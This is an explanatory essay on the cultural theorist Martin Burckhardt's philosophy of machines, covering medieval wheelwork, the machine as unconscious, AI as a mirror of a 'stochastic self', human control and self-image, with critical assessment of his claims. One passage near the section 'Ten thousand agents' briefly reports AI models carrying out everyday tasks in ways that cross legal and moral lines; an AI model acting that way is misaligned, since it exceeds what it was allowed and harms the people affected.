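# Martin Burckhardt on machine autonomy, artificial intelligence and human self-understanding

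## Who is Martin Burckhardt, and what does Burckhardt mean by a machine?

Martin Burckhardt, born in Fulda in 1957, is a German cultural theorist, audio artist and lecturer who lives in Berlin. For more than thirty years he has written about how machines change the way people think, trade, worship and govern themselves. His central claim is that a few very general machines have fundamentally reshaped European society, and that the people living through each change hardly ever understood where it came from. He considers the computer the latest of these machines and artificial intelligence part of its history.

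Burckhardt came to computers through his work in sound. According to Hopkins Stanley's introduction to Burckhardt's *In the Working Memory*, he finished a master's thesis on the writer Walter Mehring and Dadaism in the early 1980s, then wrote a radio play about Dadaists in an old people's home. Soon he was in a recording studio full of samplers, sequencers and rhythm machines with Johannes Schmölling, who had just left the electronic band Tangerine Dream. The equipment made him wonder what a computer is. He also made hour-long radio features on subjects including artificial intelligence and medieval cathedrals, and in 1988 he published his first essay on the computer, *Digitale Metaphysik*.

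Burckhardt's first books were *Metamorphosen von Raum und Zeit* (1994), a history of perception, and *Vom Geist der Maschine* (1999), a history of cultural upheavals. *Die Scham der Philosophen* followed in 2006. He published both *Eine kurze Geschichte der Digitalisierung*, a short history of digitalisation, and *Philosophie der Maschine* in 2018. In their double review, *Rezension zu Thomas Patrick Pringle, Gertrud Koch, Bernard Stiegler* (2019), Preisker and Raskin describe *Philosophie der Maschine* as 425 aphorisms full of digressions.

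Since then Burckhardt has been writing a series, the *Psychology of the Machine*, which Stanley says will have five books. The two published so far are *Above the Sea of Air. On Discomfort in Modernity* (*Über dem Luftmeer*, 2023) and *Die Fremde in uns* (2026), which applies the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski's methods to modern society.

English readers mostly read this work in the newsletter *Ex nihilo*, where Stanley and Burckhardt publish their joint translations. Stanley often writes the introductions, and some footnotes refer to Burckhardt as "Martin", so a reader should not quote either as Burckhardt's own words.

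### From tool to workshop

In his lecture *Alien Logic*, given at the Institute for Human Sciences in Vienna on 11 May 2021, Burckhardt starts from a question a child might ask: what is a computer? He concludes that it is closer to a workshop than to a tool, because people use it to make tools, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A tool has a purpose that one can state, as a toaster makes toast, but a computer can be a typewriter, file a tax return or track a whale, and the list of its uses has no end.

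He calls the finished tool *forma formata*, a formed form, and the workshop *forma formans*, a forming form. He calls a machine of the workshop kind a universal machine. The idea goes back at least to *In the Working Memory*, first published in German in 1990, where he compared the computer to money. The computer can be converted into any tool that can be written in binary code, just as money can be converted into any commodity.

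The phrase "universal machine" usually refers to the machine Alan Turing described in 1936, which can do the work of any other computing machine once it has a description of that machine. Burckhardt uses the phrase much more loosely, to mean a machine with no single purpose. He also claims, as Turing did not, that such a machine leaves its own form on whatever is made with it. In *Über dem Luftmeer*, he writes that every piece of software, however novel, repeats the logic of zero and one. The claim about form matters more later, because his argument requires the machine to do more than make many tools possible. It must also shape what people do with it, and then the people themselves.

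For Burckhardt, a machine does not have to be a physical device. His modern example is an algorithm that learns to recognise cats from countless photographs, which does something machine-like without having a body. His historical argument starts with the Greek word *mechané*, which he says the Greeks used before they applied it to any object. The oldest object he can connect with it is the crane that lowered a god onto the stage in the tragedies of the fifth century BC, the original *deus ex machina*. He traces the word to an Indo-European root for might and magic, and translates it as cunning or, more fully, as a deception of nature. He therefore sees a machine as an idea for getting round nature first, and a physical object second.

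"Deception of nature" is a strong translation of *mechané*, which could mean any contrivance or expedient, but it does have ancient support. The *Mechanical Problems*, a Greek treatise long attributed to Aristotle, opens by explaining that people need skill to produce effects that go against nature, and that *mechané* is the part of skill that helps them do this.

Burckhardt's definition conflicts with a familiar theory of technology, which he associates with the anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan. On that theory, tools extend human capacities, so the hammer is a stronger fist, the book an external memory, and the computer an external brain. Burckhardt objects that the letters of the alphabet, money that earns interest, and the binary algebra behind the computer have no precedent in the body. He calls this kind of thing "alien logic", meaning that people invented these forms but find no model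 for them in nature.

### The wheelwork automaton

Burckhardt thinks there were universal machines before the computer. His earliest case is the Greek alphabet, which he pairs with the casting of metal gods on Crete. His most fully developed case is the wheelwork automaton, a gear mechanism that craftsmen put to one use after another in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. It could supply power in a water, wind or tide mill, move a group of figures from behind a cathedral façade, or drive a clock that gave a whole town the same hour. It could also play music, and Burckhardt links the idea of programmable time to the notation of polyphony.

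Burckhardt (2024) explains in *Blackbox Psychotope* that these uses all break time, space and movement into separate steps that someone can arrange in advance. He then looks for the same operation in society. His examples include the standardised components of Gothic cathedrals and the formation of guilds. Another is the thirteenth-century Florentine textile trade, which already distinguished more than twenty steps of work and which he takes as a craft organised on the model of the gear train. He includes interest too, because once people measure time and try to use it rationally, elapsed time has a price, which the lender charges. People learned to value punctuality, precision and "tact" as character traits. The German *Takt* also means a musical beat and the cycle of a machine, which is presumably why he includes the word.

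Burckhardt asks his Vienna audience to imagine a scholastic monk, to show how someone could live inside all this and miss it. The monk has heard, with admiration, that one famous scholar describes God as a clockmaker and that another urges princes to think of their bodies as clockwork. He sees the cathedral clock and its moving figures as evidence of God's greatness. He has also heard a horror story from the Cistercian writer Caesarius of Heisterbach about a dead usurer, Jutta von Frechen. Her corpse lies still while a priest prays over it, but when he stops, its hands start counting money.

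The monk loves the clock and wants the usurer to burn in hell. He sees no connection between them, because to him the clock is a marvel and usury is a sin. Burckhardt thinks both come from the same *forma formans*, and that the monk advances it by resisting usury. The Church finds that preaching against interest achieves little, so it makes room for purgatory, where usurers can work off their debt. Then it sells indulgences, which are in effect cheques against that debt. While fighting the merchants' accounting, the Church thus teaches ordinary believers to keep accounts of their souls. The trade in indulgences eventually becomes a scandal that helps bring on the Reformation.

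### Why the machine is the unconscious

The monk is the clearest way into the most peculiar of Burckhardt's formulas, that the machine is the unconscious. The formula attributes no hidden mind to the mill. It says that a common cause organises what people do, want and believe, and that they know only its effects. He builds a German pun into the name for this cause, *Gesellschaftstriebwerk*: a *Triebwerk* is an engine, and *Trieb* is Freud's word for a drive. The shared mental world that such an engine produces he calls a psychotope, by analogy with "biotope". (The architect Richard Neutra had used the word of Venice in 1962, as Burckhardt learned later.)

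Freud places the unconscious in the individual, while Burckhardt places it between people, in their tools, institutions and ways of talking. Burckhardt's simplest illustration is a banknote, an abstract sign that takes hold of a person's mind while lying in plain view. Freud's unconscious also has no history. It contains neither time nor negation, and it leads back to the same scenes, the primal horde and the murder of the father. The psychotope changes when the universal machine changes, and new desires come with it. Burckhardt mentions people who have cosmetic surgery to look like their own profile picture, a wish that no primal scene explains. Jung's unconscious is collective, but Burckhardt rejects it for the same reason, because its archetypes are supposed to have always existed.

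Burckhardt also claims a precedent older than Freud. In 1818 the psychiatrist Johann Christian Heinroth wrote of an *Über-Uns*, an "Over-Us" that spans the inner life of a community. According to Burckhardt, Freud took this idea and narrowed it to the individual to get the *Über-Ich*, the superego.

One part of the comparison with Freud seems weaker than Burckhardt allows. For Freud, repression is active, in that something in the person keeps an unbearable thought out of awareness. Burckhardt says that what people repress in the psychotope is not a single trauma but something too familiar, like the air they breathe, buried under the many tools the workshop has produced. That describes well how people fail to notice something, but it isn't yet repression. He can offer a motive for repression in the case of interest on loans, where the scholastics had doctrine to protect, but people had no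 such motive to repress the watermill.

### Does the chronology hold?

Burckhardt places the wheelwork automaton in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries and cites the historian Lynn White, who described a medieval industrial revolution. This is a defensible date for a boom in mills, but far too late for their first appearance. Vitruvius described a geared watermill in the first century BC, and the Domesday survey of 1086 recorded roughly six thousand mills in England. The windmill was new in the late twelfth century, as was the growing use of water power for jobs other than grinding grain, such as fulling cloth.

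A bigger problem is that Burckhardt's monk combines details from a span of about 150 years, and for much of that time there was no mechanical clock for him to admire. Caesarius told the story of the counting corpse around 1220, while the scholar who compared the heavens to a clock is probably Nicole Oresme, writing in the 1370s. In 1271 the astronomer Robertus Anglicus wrote that clockmakers were trying to build a wheel that would turn exactly once a day but had not quite managed it. Weight-driven clocks appear in church records over the following decades, and public clocks that strike equal hours spread through the towns in the fourteenth century.

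This matters for the causal claim. In the Vienna lecture Burckhardt calls interest nothing more than the mechanical clock's promise of rationality. But usurers alarmed preachers before the clock existed, and Babylonian and Roman lenders had charged interest long before that. He could reply that the real cause is wheelwork in general, and that the clock is one late product of it. But mills had by then been turning for more than a thousand years without producing the effects he describes. His claim is strongest for punctuality, because cloth towns in the fourteenth century did use bells and clocks to regulate the working day. The division of labour in Florence looks more like a result of long-distance trade and a large market than of wheelwork.

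Burckhardt calls both of his main examples, wheelwork and the computer, universal, but they differ in how they take on new functions. A computer changes from a typewriter to a tax form when someone loads another program, whereas a mill can't be turned into a clock that way. Millwrights and clockmakers use common principles, but if that is enough to make wheelwork universal, the lever and the wheel would seem to qualify too.

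### Reading symptoms

Another reason Burckhardt calls the medieval machine unconscious is that hardly anyone at the time wrote about it. Histories of philosophy begin the mechanical age with Descartes in the seventeenth century. Burckhardt, who speaks of total amnesia, says that either Descartes was several centuries late or the twelfth-century automaton was a "thing without a thinker".

Medieval writers were not that silent about machines. Hugh of St Victor, teaching in Paris in the 1120s, included the mechanical arts in his scheme of knowledge. He glossed "mechanical" as "adulterate" because the craftsman's product borrows its form from nature, which is very close to Burckhardt's reading of *mechané*. The monk's clockmaker God is also an example of medieval writing about machines. A narrower version of the claim may well be true, that medieval authors discussed mills, clocks and usury but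 did not connect them.

Burckhardt argues that a cause its contemporaries never named can be recognised by its symptoms. The historian should read a sermon or a doctrine as an analyst reads a patient's story, without taking it at face value, and ask how it relates to the machine. Historians can reasonably explain events by causes that nobody knew of at the time, such as the bacterium that caused medieval plague deaths. But they can identify that bacterium independently, from DNA in the teeth of the dead, whereas Burckhardt has only his interpretation to link the symptoms to their cause. Nothing the Church did could count against that interpretation, because he treats condemning interest as resistance to the psychotope, selling indulgences as the psychotope prevailing, and silence as repression.

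Burckhardt's boldest reading, that the dogma of the Immaculate Conception was a kind of thinking machine, shows the risk of his approach. He studied the dogma after noticing that Gothic cathedrals honoured the Virgin Mary while a money economy grew up around them, and he decided that it was a way to imagine reproduction without nature. He cheerfully calls this a double blasphemy, against church history and the history of technology. He told his audience that the cathedrals were "all" Notre Dame, but the one in Bourges is dedicated to St Stephen and the one in Cologne to St Peter. He also explains the Immaculate Conception through Origen's idea that Mary conceived Jesus through the ear, which is a different doctrine. The Immaculate Conception concerns Mary's own freedom from original sin. Bernard of Clairvaux and Thomas Aquinas both opposed it, and it became dogma only in 1854.

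Comparing regions is a fairer test, and Burckhardt supplies material for it in *Blackbox Psychotope*. He says that the new order took root only where cathedrals, universities and guilds grew out of the wheelwork, and that punctuality meant nothing in Japan before the Meiji period. Evidence can count against such a comparison, and some of the evidence does. Su Song built a water-driven astronomical clock tower in China in the 1090s, with moving figures to announce the hours. In 1206 the engineer al-Jazari, working in what is now south-eastern Turkey, described geared water-raising machines and musical automata in detail. Both societies had such wheelwork well before the first mechanical clocks in Europe, and neither became what Burckhardt calls proto-capitalist Gothic Europe. Preisker and Raskin similarly object that Burckhardt measures other ways of thinking by a European standard in *Philosophie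 der Maschine* and leaves out the exchanges between cultures. Burckhardt could reply that a few showpieces at court are not a machine in everyday use. But then his explanation has to include whatever put European wheelwork into everyday use, and the machine is no longer the first cause.

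## Does Burckhardt think machines become autonomous?

In debates about AI, "autonomous" usually describes a system that pursues goals without step-by-step instruction. Burckhardt's view of AI excludes this kind of agency, because he regards AI as a mirror, which has no goals. But people also call a machine autonomous when it is no longer under human control, whether or not it has goals. Burckhardt thinks the medieval gear train had this kind of hold over society, and that the computer has it now.

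Many critics of the AI industry would agree with Burckhardt that AI is not autonomous, but would reject his view that nobody controls it. The media theorist Felix Stalder (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Öffentlichkeit*, argues that AI is not autonomous and never will be, but that people use it to push public debate in the direction they want.

### The stochastic self

In *The Man of the Crowd*, a lecture that Ex nihilo published in November 2025, Burckhardt argues that artificial intelligence is "really more like pseudo-intelligence" and that it mirrors a "mediocre" version of ourselves. He means "mediocre" literally, as something that lies in the middle. When someone types a question into ChatGPT or Claude, or asks Stable Diffusion for a picture, the program returns patterns that machine learning has found in a huge store of human work. Burckhardt calls the result our stochastic self.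 A year earlier, in *Blackbox Psychotope*, he had already described AI as a "collective, statistically averaged mirror image" that people mistake for a higher intelligence.

If AI is a mirror, people who hope for a superintelligence misunderstand what they are looking at. Burckhardt names the inventor Ray Kurzweil as someone who makes this mistake, and attributes it to transference, Freud's term for redirecting feelings from one relationship onto someone else. In June 2025, a short note in the same newsletter had rejected the ideas of a superintelligence and of a new biological species.

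The lecture takes its title from an 1840 story by Edgar Allan Poe. The narrator, recovering from an illness, sits at the window of a London coffee house and sorts the evening crowd into types. He recognises senior clerks by the right ear, which sticks out from years of holding a pen. Then he notices an old man who fits none of his types, and follows him through the night and all the next day. The old man hurries to wherever people are gathering and becomes desperate when they go home. When the narrator stops in front of him and stares him in the face, the old man walks on without noticing. The narrator gives up and decides that the old man is "the type and the genius of deep crime", who refuses to be alone and, like a certain German book, does not let himself be read.

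Burckhardt reads the narrator as a statistician and the old man as someone who has lost his inner centre of gravity and is pulled along by whatever happens around him. He adds that Poe wrote the story after reading *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* by Charles Babbage, who designed an early computer and founded what became the Royal Statistical Society. Burckhardt can therefore use the story to connect statistics, the computer and the crowd. The narrator sorts people into types, as machine learning sorts their texts and pictures. Burckhardt sees the old man in the program's output, which fluently reproduces everyone's manner but has no centre of its own.

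The story fits this purpose less well than Burckhardt suggests. The old man catches the narrator's attention through what Poe calls the "absolute idiosyncrasy" of his expression, whereas a statistical average should be the easiest face in the street to read. The narrator says that following the man further would be useless because he will learn nothing more. The explanation that the man has lost his centre is Burckhardt's own. The old man resembles a person who cannot put down a phone more than he resembles the text a language model produces.

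### Poe, Babbage and the French calculators

Burckhardt's claim about Poe is chronologically possible, since Babbage's treatise came out in 1837. Poe also knew of Babbage and discussed his calculating machine in an 1836 essay on a chess-playing automaton. But the treatise is a work of theology and has little to do with city crowds. Babbage argues in it that God could have arranged miracles in advance, just as the maker of a calculating engine can set it to follow one rule for a very long time and then switch to another.

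One chapter does partly resemble the story. In it, Babbage writes that every movement leaves a permanent trace in the air and in matter, so a murderer carries the evidence of his crime in the atoms of his body. Poe ends with the opposite idea, a crime that nobody can read. He may have been answering Babbage, but the resemblance is weak evidence, and Charles Dickens is a more obvious model. In 1836 Poe reviewed Dickens's sketches of London life, one of which is about gin shops, and the old man in Poe's story wanders to a gin palace. Burckhardt treats what is at best a possibility about Poe's reading as a fact.

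His other historical claim, that Babbage's Analytical Engine put 10,000 French "calculation slaves" out of work, is wrong. Babbage began designing the engine in 1834 and never completed it. The French calculators worked in the 1790s for the engineer Gaspard de Prony, who divided the work of computing enormous tables of logarithms into three tiers. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into simple steps, and sixty to eighty people did the addition and subtraction. They had finished some thirty years before Babbage drew up his plans, and people continued to work as calculators well into the twentieth century.

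The true story would have suited Burckhardt better, because in it people organised themselves like a machine before the machine existed. Babbage admired de Prony's scheme, described it in a book of 1832, and wanted an engine to do the work of the bottom tier. Adolphe Quetelet's "average man" is also a closer ancestor of the stochastic self than Poe's old man. Quetelet, the Belgian astronomer who encouraged Babbage and others to found the statistical society in 1834, introduced the concept in 1835 and treated real individuals as deviations from the average man.

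### Ten thousand agents

We can now test whether a mirror of the crowd can only be mediocre. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. The rules allowed a solution in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

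OpenAI published such a solution on 8 September 2026. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*, and a computer checked the proof. If all the agents ran the whole time, they did about a hundred years of continuous work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with a great deal of help from AI, that the speed can become infinite even with no outside force. Terence Tao described it that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*, and it also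 has a version that a computer can check.

It is hard to see how an average could do this, since the average of everything people had written about the problem was that nobody knew the answer. Burckhardt seems wrong to infer "mediocre" from "statistical". A language model learns from many people's writing how likely different continuations are, including rare ones, and does not blend them into one. Developers then train it further on problems with checkable answers and reinforce the attempts that succeed. When thousands of agents try different routes and a program tests each step of a proof against the axioms, the process does nearly the opposite of averaging, because it keeps the one route that works, however unlikely it was.

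There are other examples. hpd's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a report on a symposium in Nuremberg, mentions an AI that solves hundreds of the most demanding mathematical problems. Burckhardt had conceded in the lecture that AI can look more intelligent than whole cohorts of undergraduates, but that comparison already understated what AI could do. Four months before the lecture, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

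One possible defence of Burckhardt, which is a reconstruction and not his own reply, is that the crowd is cleverer than the word "mediocre" implies. Mathematics is a collective achievement, the agents drew on the writing of thousands of mathematicians, and if Buckmaster is right, the machine reproduced one man's approach without his name. That would be a striking case of the man of the crowd. But a method is not yet a proof, human mathematicians borrow methods all the time, and this defence gives up the claim that the mirror shows only the middle.

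The defender could also say that true intelligence requires knowing which problems are worth solving, not just solving them. People posed the Navier–Stokes problem, and people at OpenAI chose to attack it. The German philosopher Dieter Mersch holds a similar view. According to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's report *AI真正危險不是超越人類 哲學家警告：人類文化恐走向平庸* (2026), he considers AI a mathematical machine despite its astonishing feats, and worries that human culture will become mediocre. This position is coherent, and it attributes the mediocrity to the people who rely on the machine rather than to the machine. But it makes "pseudo-intelligence" a matter of definition. Burckhardt never defines true intelligence in the lecture, and if the term excludes even solving the Navier–Stokes problem, we can't infer anything about what machines will be able to do from the claim that they lack it.

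The most promising defence comes from Burckhardt himself. At the start of the lecture, he says that the software he uses with DALL-E and Google's Veo to turn essays into images produces compositions that "even the most fantastical mind could hardly conceive". That description would not suit a mediocre mirror. He attributes the results to the richness of language, so he might say that people who bring more to the machine get more from it. This fits the November proof, in which two experts worked with AI on a problem they knew well. It fits the September proof less well, because most of the work happened between the agents.

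In the September case, people set the goal, but the agents pursued it for more than three days without step-by-step instruction, which is enough to make them autonomous in the usual sense. The hpd report gives another example, AI models that carry out everyday tasks in ways that cross legal and moral lines. Burckhardt's examples in the lecture are all programs that answer one request with one text or picture. The mirror is a fair image for those programs, but it fits poorly for a system that chooses how to carry out its task.

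### Why nobody controls the machine

Burckhardt has better reasons for denying human control, and they do not depend on any of this. He starts with the hammer, which a person picks up already knowing what it is for and puts down once the nail is in. In Leroi-Gourhan's theory of tools as extensions of the body, every machine is a more elaborate hammer. It extends the fist of the person using it, so it still belongs to that person and does what their fist would do.

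Burckhardt objects that the alphabet, interest and binary logic have no model in the body. If he is right, people can't work out what such things are for from a bodily need they already had. They find out by using them, and change in the process. In the Vienna lecture *Alien Logic*, Burckhardt says, borrowing Nietzsche's phrase, that anyone who tries to "philosophize with a hammer" about the universal machine will end up deceiving themselves.

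He illustrates this with a remark he credits to Steve Jobs, that the computer is the solution and what we need is the problem. He gives no source for it in either text where he uses it, and Jobs is much better known for calling the computer a bicycle for the mind, a phrase that sums up Leroi-Gourhan's theory. Whoever said it, the remark fits the computer's history. People had hammers because they had things to hit, but they had computers before anybody wanted a spreadsheet or a social network. Burckhardt thinks this order of events makes sense if we picture the computer as a space instead of an object, a continent that people live on and explore over generations without ever seeing all of it. He therefore thinks intellectuals who say they have things under control are flattering themselves: "You're in it, but you can't control it."

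This is also what he means in the lecture when he adapts John F. Kennedy and tells the audience to ask what the machine wants from them. He doesn't mean it literally, since he denies elsewhere that the machine has a will, and a footnote in the English version, probably by Hopkins Stanley, describes the psychotope as lacking mastery and agency. He is referring to what people must become in order to live with the machine. The clock, for example, required people to be punctual. In the 2025 lecture Burckhardt adds the example of a call-centre agent who reads from a script, and says that the caller is by then talking to an android. Companies had made the job mechanical long before a machine could do it, much as de Prony had done with arithmetic.

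Leroi-Gourhan deserves a fairer hearing than he gets here, because he did not think that people simply command their extended organs. In *Gesture and Speech*, published in the 1960s, he argued that humans hand over one function after another, first to tools and eventually to electronic memory, and that this changes the human species. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler built on his work and reached a position close to Burckhardt's. In their review, Preisker and Raskin discuss an essay in which Stiegler argues that people transfer their knowledge to automatic systems and then fail to reabsorb it, and so lose the ability to think critically about those systems. They note that Burckhardt and Stiegler both reject the idea of an independent subject who first creates technology and then determines what it does. Since Stiegler reached that conclusion while building on the extension theory, Burckhardt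 evidently does not need to reject the theory to reach it, as he thinks he does.

Burckhardt denies that the system runs itself, even if people are not in charge of it. In *Die Fremde in uns*, he mocks the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described society as a system that produces and organises itself. Burckhardt says Luhmann turns human work into a self-organising whole by something like the Catholic miracle of transubstantiation. Nobody who looks at the score of a symphony or the plan of a computer chip, he says, would take it for a product of evolution. So people made every part of the machine, although nobody controls the whole. Both can be true, because people often produce things together that none of them planned. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson noticed in 1767 that nations stumble upon institutions that result from human action but not from human design, and the same is true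 of languages and market prices.

Burckhardt tends to assume that people cannot steer what they cannot foresee, although sometimes they can. In *Blackbox Psychotope* he writes that any attempt to escape the psychotope of a universal machine is "doomed to failure", because it makes people into useful idiots of what they are fighting. British factory workers did not escape the clock, but in 1847 they won a law that limited the working day of women and young people in textile mills to ten hours. Burckhardt could fairly reply that a limit counted in hours only strengthens the clock's hold, but the law also let workers go home earlier.

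He doesn't really believe that steering is hopeless either. In the same essay, he imagines a head of government in the 1990s bringing scientists together, as the United States did at Los Alamos in the 1940s, to build a digital education system that adapts to each child. Burckhardt says this would have been easy, and blames the system's absence on people who wanted to protect their privileges. That blame makes sense only if steering was possible. He can still defend the view that no one can own or survey the whole, and that those who try to stand outside it usually end up serving it.

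### Thinking without a thinker

The publisher's description of Burckhardt's *Philosophie der Maschine* presents machines as far more impressive than the 2025 lecture does. It advertises "Denken ohne Denker" (thinking without a thinker) and describes an explosion of machine intelligences while philosophy retreats. The contrast with "pseudo-intelligence" makes it look as if Burckhardt changed his mind.

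Thinking without a thinker probably doesn't refer to a computer that has begun to think. A blurb is weak evidence of an author's views, and the book itself, as Preisker and Raskin describe it, is about "the thing that precedes thinking". Its main thesis is that the machine is the unconscious of philosophy, because philosophers deny the conditions that made their own thought possible. On this reading, the phrase describes ideas that people put into practice before anyone formulates them, as when Burckhardt calls the twelfth-century automaton a thing without a thinker. In the Vienna lecture he even uses "artificial intelligence" for what the ancient Greeks created with the alphabet and metal casting. He means human intelligence that had become a technique, which people then used without remembering where it came from.

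Burckhardt's tone has changed, though his theory has not. In 2018 and 2021 he emphasized the machine's importance because he was trying to persuade philosophers to take it seriously as a form of thought. By 2024 he was playing it down for a public that took chatbots for minds.

Burckhardt does not directly address whether a machine could be conscious in these lectures and essays. He comes closest in the notes to a podcast conversation with Elena Esposito, a sociologist who teaches in Bielefeld and Bologna. He dismisses the question "Will the computer replace humans?" as a phantasm, and praises Esposito for asking what it means for a society to communicate with machines it does not understand. Her answer, in *Artificial Communication* (2022), is that algorithms can take part in communication without being intelligent. This suits Burckhardt because it lets him study how such machines affect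 people while leaving open what, if anything, goes on inside them.

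## How does the machine change the way people see themselves?

Burckhardt thinks people picture God, and then themselves, in the image of the machine they live with. According to the publisher's text for *Philosophie der Maschine* on the audiobook service BookBeat, European culture recast God as a theatrical event, then as a clockmaker and finally as a programmer. The theatrical event is the god whom a crane lowered onto the Greek stage. The clockmaker belongs to the age of the wheelwork automaton, when scholars also told princes to think of their bodies as clockwork. In the Vienna lecture, Burckhardt adds that God became a philologist after Greek ideas about the written word had entered Jewish and Christian theology.

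Burckhardt's account of the self begins with how the Greeks cast metal statues of their gods. A sculptor shaped a figure in soft wax, covered it in plaster, melted out the wax and poured metal into the hollow. The material no longer resisted, so the sculptor could make any shape he could imagine. Burckhardt believes the Greeks came to see the body in the same way, as something to mould in the gymnasium, and that individuals then began to say "I" with conviction. On this account, the independent individual whom people now want to defend against the computer is the product of an earlier machine, which helps to explain why Burckhardt is so calm about losing that individual.

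The idea of God as a programmer is easy to document. Babbage compared miracles to the workings of a calculating engine before anyone had built a general-purpose computer, and in the 1960s the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed that the universe itself is a computation. The idea of the body as clockwork is harder to link to the clock, because its best-known champions, Descartes and Hobbes, wrote in the seventeenth century. In conversation with Bernhard Pörksen in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum also puts the mechanical view of human beings at about three hundred years old. If self-image follows the machine with a delay of several centuries, many other causes could have intervened.

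People can also use machine metaphors for themselves without believing they are machines. Pörksen reminds Weizenbaum that people talk about having a screw loose or blowing a fuse. Weizenbaum replies that all understanding works by comparison, and that he objects only when someone says a person is *nothing more than* a machine, as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky did when he called the brain a meat machine. Burckhardt's history provides plenty of metaphors, but much less evidence that ordinary people took them literally.

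### A fourth humiliation

In his 2025 lecture *The Man of the Crowd*, Burckhardt adds digitalisation to Freud's list of blows to human pride. He attributes the list to *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930), but Freud had already set it out in a 1917 essay, translated into English as *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis* (1920). Copernicus removed the earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that humans descend from other animals, and psychoanalysis taught that the ego "is not master in its own house". Freud considered this third blow the most painful, because people humbled by the outside world can still feel sovereign in their own minds.

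Burckhardt argues that the digital humiliation is worse than all of these because it reaches everyone, while the earlier ones troubled only a small elite.

The list is less solid than its fame suggests. Scientific American's *Copernicus, Darwin and Freud* points out that Freud did not originate the idea that Copernicus and Darwin had deflated humanity. In medieval cosmology the centre was also the lowest place, furthest from heaven, so moving the Earth away from it was not obviously a demotion. Darwin upset people far beyond an elite. In the 1920s American preachers, parents and state legislators fought over whether schools could teach evolution.

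Burckhardt is more convincing about how the digital blow reaches people. Freud also wrote that psychoanalysis touches every individual personally, but he meant that everyone has an unconscious, and people had to learn the theory before it could offend them. A translator whose customers switch to a machine feels the digital blow without having to learn a theory first.

Burckhardt borrows the term "Promethean shame" from the philosopher Günther Anders, who used it in 1956 for the shame people feel when faced with the perfection of things they have made. Anders had visited an exhibition of new machines in California with a friend, who fell silent and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that his friend was ashamed of having been born rather than designed. Burckhardt sums up this shame as "I am, but I am not."

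Burckhardt's use of Anders in this lecture is odd, because Anders's kind of shame requires a machine that outdoes people, and Burckhardt goes on to say that AI shows us only our stochastic self, a mediocre average. If people feel ashamed in front of such a machine, it is probably because they recognise themselves in it. A man who is proud of his way with words sees a chatbot finish his sentence exactly as he would have, and realises that anyone might have written it. That is humiliating too, but it differs from the shame of facing a superior machine. After the mathematical proofs of 2026, a mathematician has reason to feel the shame Anders described, while someone who writes cover letters may feel humiliated by how ordinary their writing is.

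Weizenbaum accepted Anders's diagnosis but told Pörksen that programmers also feel pride, since they wrote the program that makes them feel inferior. Most people who use AI didn't help make it, so they don't have this consolation. Weizenbaum also rejected the comfort of listing what machines still can't do, because this still measures human beings against the machine. Burckhardt's word "pseudo-intelligence" offers a similar comfort.

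Some testimony suggests that the humiliation is real. Christiane Floyd, a computer scientist and friend of Weizenbaum's, writes in *From Joseph Weizenbaum to ChatGPT* that many people feel "shaken in their identity as humans" by the new systems. This is her impression, not a survey result. She also remembers an AI specialist who, decades earlier, told an audience that people are of course like machines and then asked whether anyone felt threatened.

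### In the sound studio

Burckhardt's evidence comes mostly from recording studios. As a young man he couldn't decide whether to become the next Thomas Mann or a composer. Then he sat in front of a sequencer, which could play a keyboard faster than any pianist, and wondered why he had ever bothered with scales and Czerny's exercises. Sampling unsettled him more, because it turned any sound, even that of a flushing toilet, into an instrument he could multiply at will.

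Burckhardt's main story takes place in about 1992, when he was teaching a seminar at the University of the Arts in Berlin with the musician Johannes Schmölling and the radio editor Wolfgang Bauernfeind. Bauernfeind wanted to show the student sound engineers how professionals worked at the public broadcaster. Burckhardt advised against it. The university studio was fully digital, while the station's engineers were unwilling even to touch their multitrack machine. Fifteen minutes into the visit, a student whispered to him, "Tell me, Martin, are they serious?" A few years later, one of the station's engineers stopped Burckhardt in a corridor and asked whether someone like himself could find work in the private sector.

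Burckhardt concludes that people resist new tools because these threaten their self-image. But the engineer in the corridor was asking about a job, and his colleagues may have ignored the multitrack machine because they had secure posts and nothing to gain from learning it, a common explanation in large organisations. Burckhardt himself is a partial counterexample, since he responded to the sequencer, which destroyed his idea of virtuosity, by spending years in studios. A threat to self-image can evidently make people curious as well as defensive, so it can't explain resistance on its own.

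### Weizenbaum's secretary

Burckhardt also tells a story that he says he heard from Weizenbaum in the late 1980s, while travelling across the United States to interview AI pioneers. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, often considered the first chatbot, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's statements into questions. In Burckhardt's version, Weizenbaum noticed that his secretary was always typing, although he gave her little to do. One day he looked over her shoulder and found that she was using his program as a substitute therapist.

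Weizenbaum told the story differently in print. Berry and Ciston (2024), who believe they have identified the secretary, quote his accounts from 1967 and 1976. In the earlier one, she asks for permission to talk to the system, types a few sentences while he watches, then turns round and says, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" She has barely started using the system, and he doesn't discover a secret habit. Weizenbaum may have embellished the story when he told it twenty years later, or Burckhardt may have embellished it in remembering it.

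The difference affects what the story can prove. A woman who confides in a program day after day seems to have formed some attachment to it, but one who asks her boss to leave may just not want him to read what she is about to type.

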